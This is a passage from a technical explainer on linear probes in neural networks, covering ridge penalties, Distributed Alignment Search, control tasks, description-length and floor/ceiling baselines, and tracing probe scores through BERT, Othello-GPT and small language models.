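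A very large penalty causes the opposite problem, because the direction then approaches c, and accidental covariance is largest along the highest-variance directions. Ridge regression with a moderate penalty suppresses both problems.

The penalty also turns the reading direction towards the writing direction. In the two-sensor example, ridge regression gives a weight vector proportional to (1 + λ/n, −1):

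| λ/n | Direction | Angle to writing direction | Correlation of score with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 27° | 0.89 |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 6° | 0.74 |

The penalty that gives the best predictions may not give the best direction. Haufe and colleagues warn that regularisation doesn't by itself make weights interpretable, because a penalty on w doesn't correspond to a reasonable assumption about a.

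### Distributed Alignment Search

Judging a direction by its effect on the model requires a reference that doesn't come from a probe. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns directions from the results of interventions.

DAS starts from a hypothesis about a variable, such as a person's birth year, and from two inputs, a base and a source. It multiplies both hidden states by a rotation matrix Q, replaces a few entries of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotates the result back. The model then finishes its run. If the swapped entries hold the birth year and nothing else, the output should be the one for the base person with the source's birth year. Gradient descent adjusts Q to bring the output closer to this prediction,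 and new pairs of inputs test the result. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

new h = h of base + (v · h of source − v · h of base) v

The researcher must decide how many entries to swap, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number too.

A successful swap doesn't prove that the variable is a basic term. In their first experiments, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match for lexical entailment, the relation between "dog" and "animal", but could split that representation further into the identities of the two words. A search over directions may also find one that changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

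### Probes that predict well but change nothing

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compares least squares, ridge regression and DAS on the same hidden states. It uses two models for which the correct output after an intervention is known.

The small model is a four-layer transformer of width 64, trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model has to track the belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Emneby and colleagues computed the exact belief for every sequence of one to eight symbols and trained probes to predict it. They then shifted h along the probes' directions towards chosen beliefs and compared the model's predictions with the correct ones for those beliefs.

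The other model is Llama-2-7B, a language model with a width of 4,096. The inputs were 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", and the probes predicted the birth year from layer 8. For the intervention, Emneby and colleagues swapped the component along one direction between two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the source person's.

In this table, probe loss is the squared error in predicting the target, and intervention loss is the squared error of the output after the intervention. For ridge regression, the table gives the penalty with the lowest intervention loss.

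| Model | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
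| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares predicted best in both models, but its directions were almost perpendicular to those of DAS, and interventions along them had almost no effect. In Llama, they left the loss at 13.7, the same as without an intervention. Ridge regression came close to DAS, even though DAS did not use a probe's loss and ridge regression used interventions only to choose λ. Both methods gave only partial control. Judging by the square root of the loss, the predicted decade was off by about 3.7 decades without an intervention, 2.7 with ridge regression and 2.5 with DAS.

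Testing on held-out data reveals the problem only in Llama. With 80% of the data used for training, the least-squares loss in Llama rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge regression loss rose from 0.27 to 0.28. Textbook theory predicts roughly this increase for least squares with 4,096 weights and 6,400 training examples. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe had a lower held-out loss than ridge regression (0.00043 against 0.0049), but its directions still had no effect on the output, so good predictions on new data don't guarantee a useful direction.

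Emneby and colleagues also looked at which directions carry the least-squares weight. In the small transformer, 91.5% of the total squared weight is on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Its standard deviation is only about a billionth, so rounding errors may partly explain this result. In Llama, the weight is spread over many low-variance directions. A combination of them might still have affected the output, so Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on the 100 directions with the most weight, which hold 34.8% of the total. They found no direction that affected the output.

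The direction with the highest variance isn't necessarily the best. Llama's top principal component has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the best ridge direction, which gives it little weight. As λ increased, the ridge direction in Llama turned towards the DAS direction and then away again. Chance covariance between birth year and the high-variance components would explain the turn away. For the top component, this covariance is typically about 160/√8,000, or 1.8. That is almost as large as the covariance of 2.0 that a direction with the ridge direction's variance would have if it tracked birth year perfectly.

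Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention loss, which requires knowing what the output should be after an intervention, as one does for Othello. However, the theory and both experiments concern regression on continuous targets, while most probes, including those on Othello-GPT, are classifiers. The study also covers only one language model and one property. Except in the 80/20 test, the researchers fitted and compared their probes on the same data.

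### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

More data and a good penalty can't help if the label regularly occurs together with something else. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can do using only such correlates in ResNet50, an image classifier. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained a normal probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then trained a second probe using only images without horses. It was trained to tell 50 images that the first probe had wrongly labelled as containing a horse from other images.

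On test images, the normal probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained without examples of the concept averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for the related but different concepts sink and toilet. The 0.62 probably overstates what the probes share, because they used the same 50 negative images and the first probe selected the false positives. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence that features such as grass and fences can predict a horse fairly well.

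Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for normal probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference of means. It fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% for a probe trained to match the outline of the object, which suggests that the others lost accuracy because they had relied on the background, not just because the images looked odd. The difference of means also gave more similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for logistic regression. So although the difference of means estimates the writing direction well when the other features are unrelated to the label, it doesn't protect against features that correlate with it.

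A comparable test for an Othello probe would use positions in which one player's disc is surrounded by the other player's discs. A probe that predicts a disc's owner from the neighbouring squares would do much worse on these positions than on ordinary ones. Control tasks and simple baselines can detect other shortcuts.

### Choices and warning signs

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
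| Least squares without a penalty | The error is much higher on new data, or h hardly varies along w |
| Ridge penalty | Too small: w changes a lot with a new sample. Too large: predictions get worse and w leans towards the loudest components |
| Logistic regression | The weights keep growing during training, or another optimiser gives a different direction |
| Softmax weights as directions | Similarities between labels change after centring |
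| Difference of class means | Directions for different features resemble one another |
| Probe weights as writing directions | w and Σw point in clearly different directions |
| Training examples | Accuracy drops sharply when the feature occurs without its usual company |

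## Judging what a probe score shows

A probe that is right 90% of the time can be strong evidence about a model or no evidence. The label may be so easy to predict from the input that a probe could score well on any vector that preserves the input. The probe may have learned to do the task from its own training examples. A probe may also score nearly as well on a network with random weights as on the trained one. Researchers have proposed several checks, which compare the score with different baselines and sometimes give conflicting results.

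### Majority-class and untrained baselines

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label, which controls for uneven label frequencies. Its score depends on how that label is chosen. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues chose the most common label separately for each square and move number, which gave a higher baseline than always answering "empty".

A second baseline fits the same probe to an untrained network. Random weights change how the input is represented but rarely destroy the information in it, so a probe can often recover much of it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word embeddings and two recurrent layers above it. Their probes labeled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as plural noun. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on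 the first recurrent layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer above the same trained embeddings. Only the 0.9-point difference between the first layer and the untrained one is evidence that ELMo learned to use context. The difference was larger on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where the first layer scored 89.7% and the untrained one 79.9%.

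In *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They argue that many of the criticisms made in that period also apply to recent work with linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. If "ran" drew the tag for plural nouns, every "ran" counted as a plural noun. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

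selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes. It didn't help reduce the memorising, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

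Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim is too strong if it means that the model learned the property, because the linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 even on the untrained recurrent layer. Selectivity measures how much easier the real labels are to learn than random ones, not whether the model's training made them easy.

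There are also objections to the control task itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that a lookup table solves it best, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language partly consists of having memorised words. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags depend only on the word, and hidden states usually contain the word's identity, so a high control score may also reflect what is in the representation.

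A control task works best when it targets a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to detect "recovering" hidden states. States from early in the step-by-step answer recovered more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of their controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. An Othello version could shuffle the labels for F5 among positions with the same move number, which would keep the link between label and move number but break the label's link with the rest of the game.

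### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With three possible labels and no probe, each label takes 1.58 bits. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 84% reduces this to 0.25 bits, while one that gives it only 4% raises it to 4.6 bits.

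The receiver also needs the probe, and Voita and Titov account for this in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The online code avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses that probe to encode the next batch, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels have been sent. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for the early batches, so its code is long even if its final accuracy is high.

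The following results are for an MLP probe on ELMo, with the online code in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on context that the embeddings lack. The code is still much shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was never shorter for the random tags.

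Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the embeddings, but the codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long. The variational and online codes don't always agree. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits against 56,800), while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

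Description length is greater when a probe needs more examples to learn the task, but it doesn't subtract what a probe can learn from the input alone. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5.1 million bits, and a probe on the word embeddings alone shortens that code about thirtyfold.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues question the purpose of the whole exercise. If probing is meant to measure how much information h contains about a label T, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information:

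I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before h is known, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. An imperfect probe can only underestimate the difference between them, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however large it is. Asking whether the probe found the structure or learned the task makes no sense under this measure, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

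The network computes h from the input, so h can't contain more information about the label than the input does. If different inputs always give different hidden states, h can't contain less either, because one could in principle recover the input from it. For Othello-GPT, this would mean that an untrained network's hidden states contain complete information about the board, because the moves determine the board.

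Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT, a transformer language model, with fastText, which gives each word a vector that ignores context. BERT gave the higher estimate of part-of-speech information in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the initial uncertainty. For Turkish, its estimate was 4.2% lower. BERT's representations cannot actually contain less of this information than fastText's, so the lower estimate reflects the limits of probes trained on finite data. They concluded that researchers should define and measure how easily information can be extracted.

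In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but reject mutual information as the goal. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but it is of little use to a reader without the key. They instead use V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. This suits additive decompositions well because the claim there is that fixed directions are enough to read each feature.

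### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's score can also mislead. Suppose that a layer stores part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one given only the words. The difference would be negative even though the layer contains exactly the information that the words lack.

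Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes:

gain = score on B and h together − score on B alone

Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's word embeddings as B and measured the gain in bits. Ordinary subtraction gave the first recurrent layer 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech beyond the embeddings, and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from information already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. The choice of method made no difference for sentiment or the names of people and places.

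### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.2 could be nearly everything there was to gain or only a small part of it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, O. The ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input, I. For a numerical target T, scored by R², the share of its variance that a prediction explains, they are

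floor = 1 − average of Var(T | O) / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − average of Var(T | I) / Var(T)

The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores below the floor, its score is no evidence that h contains anything beyond the simple inputs. For labels such as "mine" and "yours", Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

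For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed three floors without simulating any flips. Each floor used all the information in the previous one and added more. The table gives normalised scores for linear probes, which reached 0.745 with absolute labels and 0.986 with relative ones.

| Inputs allowed for the floor | Floor, absolute / relative | Normalised, absolute | Normalised, relative |
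|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| + the last four moves | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| + who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 / 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

With relative labels and the highest floor, the calculation is

(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93

or 0.92 with unrounded figures. The probe recovers nearly everything that flips add to the record of who placed which disc. With absolute labels, the probe falls below the 0.80 that the same record gives. This floor is higher than the 76% baseline for a linear classifier because Garg also tried nonlinear predictors and kept the best. Much of the 0.80 comes from empty squares, which are trivial to identify. On occupied squares alone the floor is only 0.64.

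With the absolute labels, the linear probes of Li and colleagues did somewhat better on the trained network than on an untrained one. A record of placements without flips does about as well as the probes on the trained network, so training may only have made that record easier to read. If the untrained network had been the only baseline, the improvement would have looked like modest evidence of a board representation.

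Conditional probing agrees with the floor here. When Garg gave linear probes the hidden state in addition to the placement record, accuracy fell by 0.1 points with absolute labels and rose by 18 points with relative labels.

The floor doesn't control for what the probe computes itself. Garg's nonlinear probe reached 0.89 with absolute labels, or 45% of the headroom, but it could have reached that score by combining ownership with whose turn it is. Judging a powerful probe still requires measuring selectivity or description length.

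### Two ways to lose headroom

Headroom depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose that the target depends on the simple inputs O and on a hidden quantity Z, which the model has to infer from further evidence. Garg proves that headroom vanishes in two cases:

- **Weak target sensitivity.** The target barely depends on Z, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. In a version of Othello where discs hardly ever flipped, the placement record would give almost the whole board.
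- **Weak identification.** The evidence says little about Z, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. This would happen in Othello if half the moves were missing from the input.

In both cases the probe's score no longer shows whether the model infers Z. The proof uses the fact that headroom times Var(T) equals the variance, computed for fixed O and then averaged over O, of the change in the best prediction when the further evidence arrives. If the evidence never changes the best prediction, the headroom is zero and a probe has nothing to detect.

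Garg tested this on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Each study reports an effect and its sampling variance σ². The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that is not in the model's input. The best weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so the model has to estimate τ² from the spread of the reported effects. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights, and the floor used only the sampling variances.

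Garg then switched to much noisier studies:

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third on unfamiliar data, and the ceiling fell even further because noisy studies contain less information about τ². The probe still recovered about the same share of what was available, so the lower score does not by itself show that the representation broke down. Conditional probing alone would have suggested a breakdown, since its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

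This doesn't mean that the model predicted well on the new data. For the four largest of the five model sizes, prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold. It had been within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ², but on the new data it was more than twice the estimator's error. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the model has to infer τ², but the model may also have made poor use of information that a probe could still read.

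### Published probes on language models

Garg also computed floors for three well-known sets of probes on Llama-2 models. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from the hidden states for their names. Garg computed the floor for these probes by counting short runs of letters in each name, which can reveal a lot about location because place names in one country often have similar endings. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found directions that separate true statements from false ones. In 2024, Chen and colleagues read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations. For these last two sets, Garg computed the floors from runs of letters and words.

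The table gives R² for places and accuracy for the rest. Where there are two figures, the second is for a larger model. Garg set the ceiling to 1 throughout.

| Target | Floor | Published probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
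| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The worldwide result holds up, although spelling alone accounts for a large part of the raw score. The New York City result does not hold up, because the larger model's 0.36 lies inside the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but the names often include boroughs and street numbers, and a larger model might simply make better use of these clues.

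For truth, how much a high probe score shows depends on the test data. When Garg trained and tested the floor on the same set of number comparisons, it reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there would mean little. When the test switched to Spanish–English translations, the floor fell to chance, while the probes still reached 0.97. Transfer to a new topic is therefore much better evidence than accuracy on the old one. But probes trained only on statements that one number is larger than another did not transfer well to statements that one is smaller. The smaller model's probe scored 0.07, getting nearly every answer backwards, and the larger model's scored 0.55.

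The user probes are the weakest case, because all four of the main published scores lie within the floor's confidence interval. But language models wrote these conversations while playing users with given attributes, so the text contains clues to those attributes by design. The model may still represent its user. Testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

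### Limits of the normalised score

The result depends on which inputs one declares simple. The absolute Othello probe recovers a third of the headroom above the lowest floor but scores well below the highest one. A rule that roughly guessed flips would raise the floor again. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe's score and, when no choice is obvious, reporting several floors from weakest to strongest.

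Estimating the reference points is another source of error. If the estimated ceiling or floor is too low, the normalised score is too high. In the meta-analysis, a linear probe scored 0.60. That is 95% of the headroom under a ceiling of 0.63, which Garg estimated with a linear predictor, but only about 73% under the exact ceiling of 0.82. Setting the ceiling to 1, as Garg did for the language models, instead lowers the normalised score of any probe above the floor.

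The floors for language models also measure something slightly different from the definition. The letters of a place name contain all the information the model received. The floor therefore depends on how much a simple predictor can learn from the probe's training examples, and more examples could raise it.

The normalised score is unstable when the headroom is small. For education, the headroom is only 0.03, so a probe one point below the floor gets −0.24. In such cases it is better to compare the raw scores and their confidence intervals.

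Even a normalised score near 1 is only evidence that a probe can read the feature from h. Testing whether the model's later layers use the feature requires interventions.

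## Splitting a hidden state by the layers that wrote it

A high probe score shows that h contains a readable feature, but not which parts of the network put it there. Because h is a running sum, we can divide the score among the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP blocks. This division is exact, but the shares are easy to misread because each part's output depends on the outputs of earlier parts.

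### The exact sum

*How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) works out the sum for BERT, where normalisation makes the contributions harder to track. BERT normalises the running sum after every block, not just the copy that a block reads, which rescales everything added so far.

If x is the vector before a block and S is the block's output, BERT's vector after the block is

g × (S + x − m) / s + b

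Here m is the mean of the entries of S + x, s is their standard deviation, and g and b are a learned gain and bias for each entry. Multiplying out gives

(g/s)S + (g/s)x − (g/s)m + b

Normalisation multiplies the old vector and the new output by the same factors, then adds two offsets. The next block does the same to the result, so each contribution to the final vector has been multiplied by the gain and the 1/s of every normalisation it passed through. Suppose there are two blocks, with gains of 1 and spreads s of 2 and 5. An entry of 20 in the embedding contributes 20/(2 × 5) = 2 to the final vector, while an entry of 20 in the second block's output contributes 20/5 = 4.

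Mickus and colleagues collect the pieces into four terms:

h = input + attention + MLP + offsets

The input term is the rescaled embedding. The attention and MLP terms are the sums of the rescaled outputs of their respective blocks, and the offsets contain the biases and mean shifts. The attention term can be split further by head and source token because, once we know a head's attention weights, its output is a weighted sum of token vectors multiplied by a fixed matrix. The sum of these terms matched BERT's actual vectors to within 10⁻⁷.

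The MLP term does not split by source in this way, because MLP blocks are nonlinear. Mickus and colleagues used almost 900,000 tokens to fit the best linear map from each block's input to its output, and these maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

The share of a term t in the whole vector h was measured as (h · t)/(h · h). The shares add up to 1, though a single share can be negative. In BERT's last layer, the input's share was only 4.5%. The MLP term had a share of 40% or more in most layers, attention never averaged above 30%, and the offsets made up as much as 23% of the output. These figures are mainly of historical interest. They describe a model from 2018 and partly reflect its design, in which an attention output passes through one more normalisation than the MLP output of the same layer.

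A readout trained on the whole sum can fail on one term even when that term contains most of the information, as one of the BERT experiments shows. A new classifier trained on the MLP term alone filled in missing words with 53.8% accuracy, close to the 55.7% for the full vector. But when BERT's own output layer received only the MLP term, its accuracy was 1.4%. Adding the offsets raised it to 48.8%, although a classifier trained on the offsets alone reached only 9.7%. A probe trained on the whole sum could fail in the same way.

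### Splitting a probe's score

The probe's score splits in the same way as h:

w · h + b = w · (embedding) + w · (attention) + w · (MLP) + w · (biases) + b

A toy probe has w = (0, 1, −1, 0) and b = 0, and a positive score means that the disc on F5 is mine. The probe takes the hidden state after normalisation, with all gains equal to 1. In the example below, the entries of h have a mean of 0 and a spread of 5.

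| Contribution | Vector | w · contribution | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −3, 3, −1) | −6 | −1.2 |
| Attention | (0, 3, −3, 0) | 6 | 1.2 |
| MLP | (6, 0, 0, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| Biases | (0, 1, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | (7, 1, −1, −7) | 2 | 0.4 |

The embedding and the attention output have the largest contributions, but they cancel. Attention may be erasing something the embedding wrote, or the cancellation may be an artifact of the probe. If two contributions always cancel along some direction, h hardly varies along it, and an unpenalised probe can put very large weights on such directions. Splitting the probe's score then gives large numbers of opposite sign that are weak evidence about the feature.

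The biases supply the whole net score here, but they are the same for every input, so they can't help distinguish one position from another. To find which contributions do, we can subtract each contribution's average over many positions before taking the dot product.

The last column freezes the normalisation scale, treating the 5 as a constant. This correctly divides up the score on this one input. It gives the MLP block a contribution of zero, but the MLP output is the main reason the spread is 5. Without it, h would be (1, 1, −1, −1), the spread would be 1, and the normalised score would be 2 instead of 0.4. Freezing the scale assumes that the spread would stay the same if a contribution changed, which is reasonable for a small contribution to a wide vector but not for one that dominates the vector's length. Probes that take h directly from the running sum, as those on Othello-GPT do,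 avoid this problem when they read h, but it remains in the layers before that point.

Even without normalisation, a component's direct contribution can differ from its total effect, which is how much the score changes when we remove the component and rerun the later layers. For example, if an attention head adds 3 to a score and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 2, removing the head lowers the score by only 1. Nanda saw hints of this in Othello-GPT, where the final MLP block lowered the score of one move, but lowered it less after Nanda altered another part of the model. Nanda suspected that training with dropout had built redundancy into the model. A component with no direct contribution can also affect the score, by supplying a later layer with what it needs to write the feature.

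### Which parts of Othello-GPT write the board

Empty squares are the simplest case because the model only has to copy past moves to the current token. Nanda and colleagues checked this using only the weights. They multiplied each move's embedding by the matrices a first-layer attention head applies to what it copies, then compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The cosine similarity averaged −0.86 over the 60 playable squares, so the heads write nearly the opposite of "empty" for every square in the move list.

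Nanda and colleagues also ran the model on 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and on versions that replaced A4 with another legal move. They projected each first-layer head's output onto the "empty" direction for A4. Some heads reacted when the player to move had placed the disc and others when the opponent had, because two of the eight heads attend only to one's own moves and three only to the opponent's. This fits the model's use of "mine" and "yours". They reported the results as probabilities, applying a softmax to each head's output separately. Raw scores would have been easier to compare because, unlike probabilities, they add up across heads.

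Ownership takes more computation, much of it in the MLP blocks. Apart from a bias, an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, of which Othello-GPT has 2,048 per layer:

m = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here z is a neuron's activation on the current input and d is its fixed output vector. The neuron adds z(w · d) to the probe's score, so w · d alone determines which label an active neuron moves the score toward.

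The neuron's input weights determine what activates it. Nanda compared the input weights of neuron 1393 in layer 5 with the probe directions and found that it seems to detect C0 empty, D1 yours and E2 mine (numbering the rows from 0). The three squares lie on a diagonal, and this pattern makes C0 a legal move. Examining when the neuron fired had revealed only the discs on D1 and E2. However, it would be better to compare input weights with the feature's writing direction than with w, because a neuron responds to how h moves when the feature changes.

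*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends earlier research that found a layer 1 neuron with a cruder rule. If someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because the opponent made the latest move and may have flipped that line. But the rule does not depend on who owned the discs, so other components have to correct it when it is wrong. If many neurons work this way, the ownership term for a square is the sum of many small contributions from several layers, some of them wrong.

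The same study searched for rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Trees trained on 6,000 games explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, which appear to compute legal moves from the model's representation of the board, while layers 0 to 4 mostly build that representation. When the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves well. Removing those neurons or fixing them at their average activations made its predictions much worse.

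A more specific test used two patterns of three squares that make the same move legal, such as one on a diagonal and one on a row. The researchers switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern. If the rules are right, this should make the model worse at predicting the move when that pattern makes it legal, but not when the other pattern does.

| Effect on the move | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
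|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The tenfold difference in the last row concerns rare cases, and the average fall is only twice as large. The table also omits the 12 squares around the centre, which the researchers excluded after finding weaker results there. With all 60 squares, the last row becomes 5.8% against 1.5%. Even for the matching pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases, so the model must have other ways to predict it.

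The rule for when a neuron fires also doesn't determine what it writes, so we need its output vector as well to say that it writes a board term. Of the four neurons that best matched the rule "G2 was just flipped", two had output vectors that pushed G2 towards "yours", and the other two did something else related to G2.

### Tracing a probe through a language model

Single neurons in language models rarely follow such clear rules. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a cross-layer transcoder. This network learns to reproduce the MLP outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature from one layer can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of later layers, so a signal that persists across layers does not need a new feature in each one.

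Researchers had mostly used transcoders to trace why a model predicts a particular next token. Palit and colleagues trace a probe's score instead. For each prompt, they freeze the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the MLP nonlinearities at their actual values. This makes the remaining computation linear, so they can graph each feature's influence on the probe, including indirect influence through other features, which a list of direct contributions would leave out. The graph is valid only near the original input.

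They used differences of class means as probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They then removed features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the next token's graph, or in both. These are two of the results for Gemma:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
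| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The tracing finds features that affect the probe, but Palit and colleagues' conclusion that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits is too strong. They chose each group of features for its influence on one target and not the other, so some separation was likely. The shared features also matter more for truthfulness than the probe's own, lowering the score by 39 points compared with 12. In Llama, removing the probe's own truthfulness features had almost no effect on the score, but that probe was right only 55.2% of the time.

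Tracing can also show that a probe relies on something other than the property it was trained to predict. The most informative sentiment feature was active in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect reviews in general. One of the main truthfulness features responds to the names of cities and countries, which are common in the training statements.

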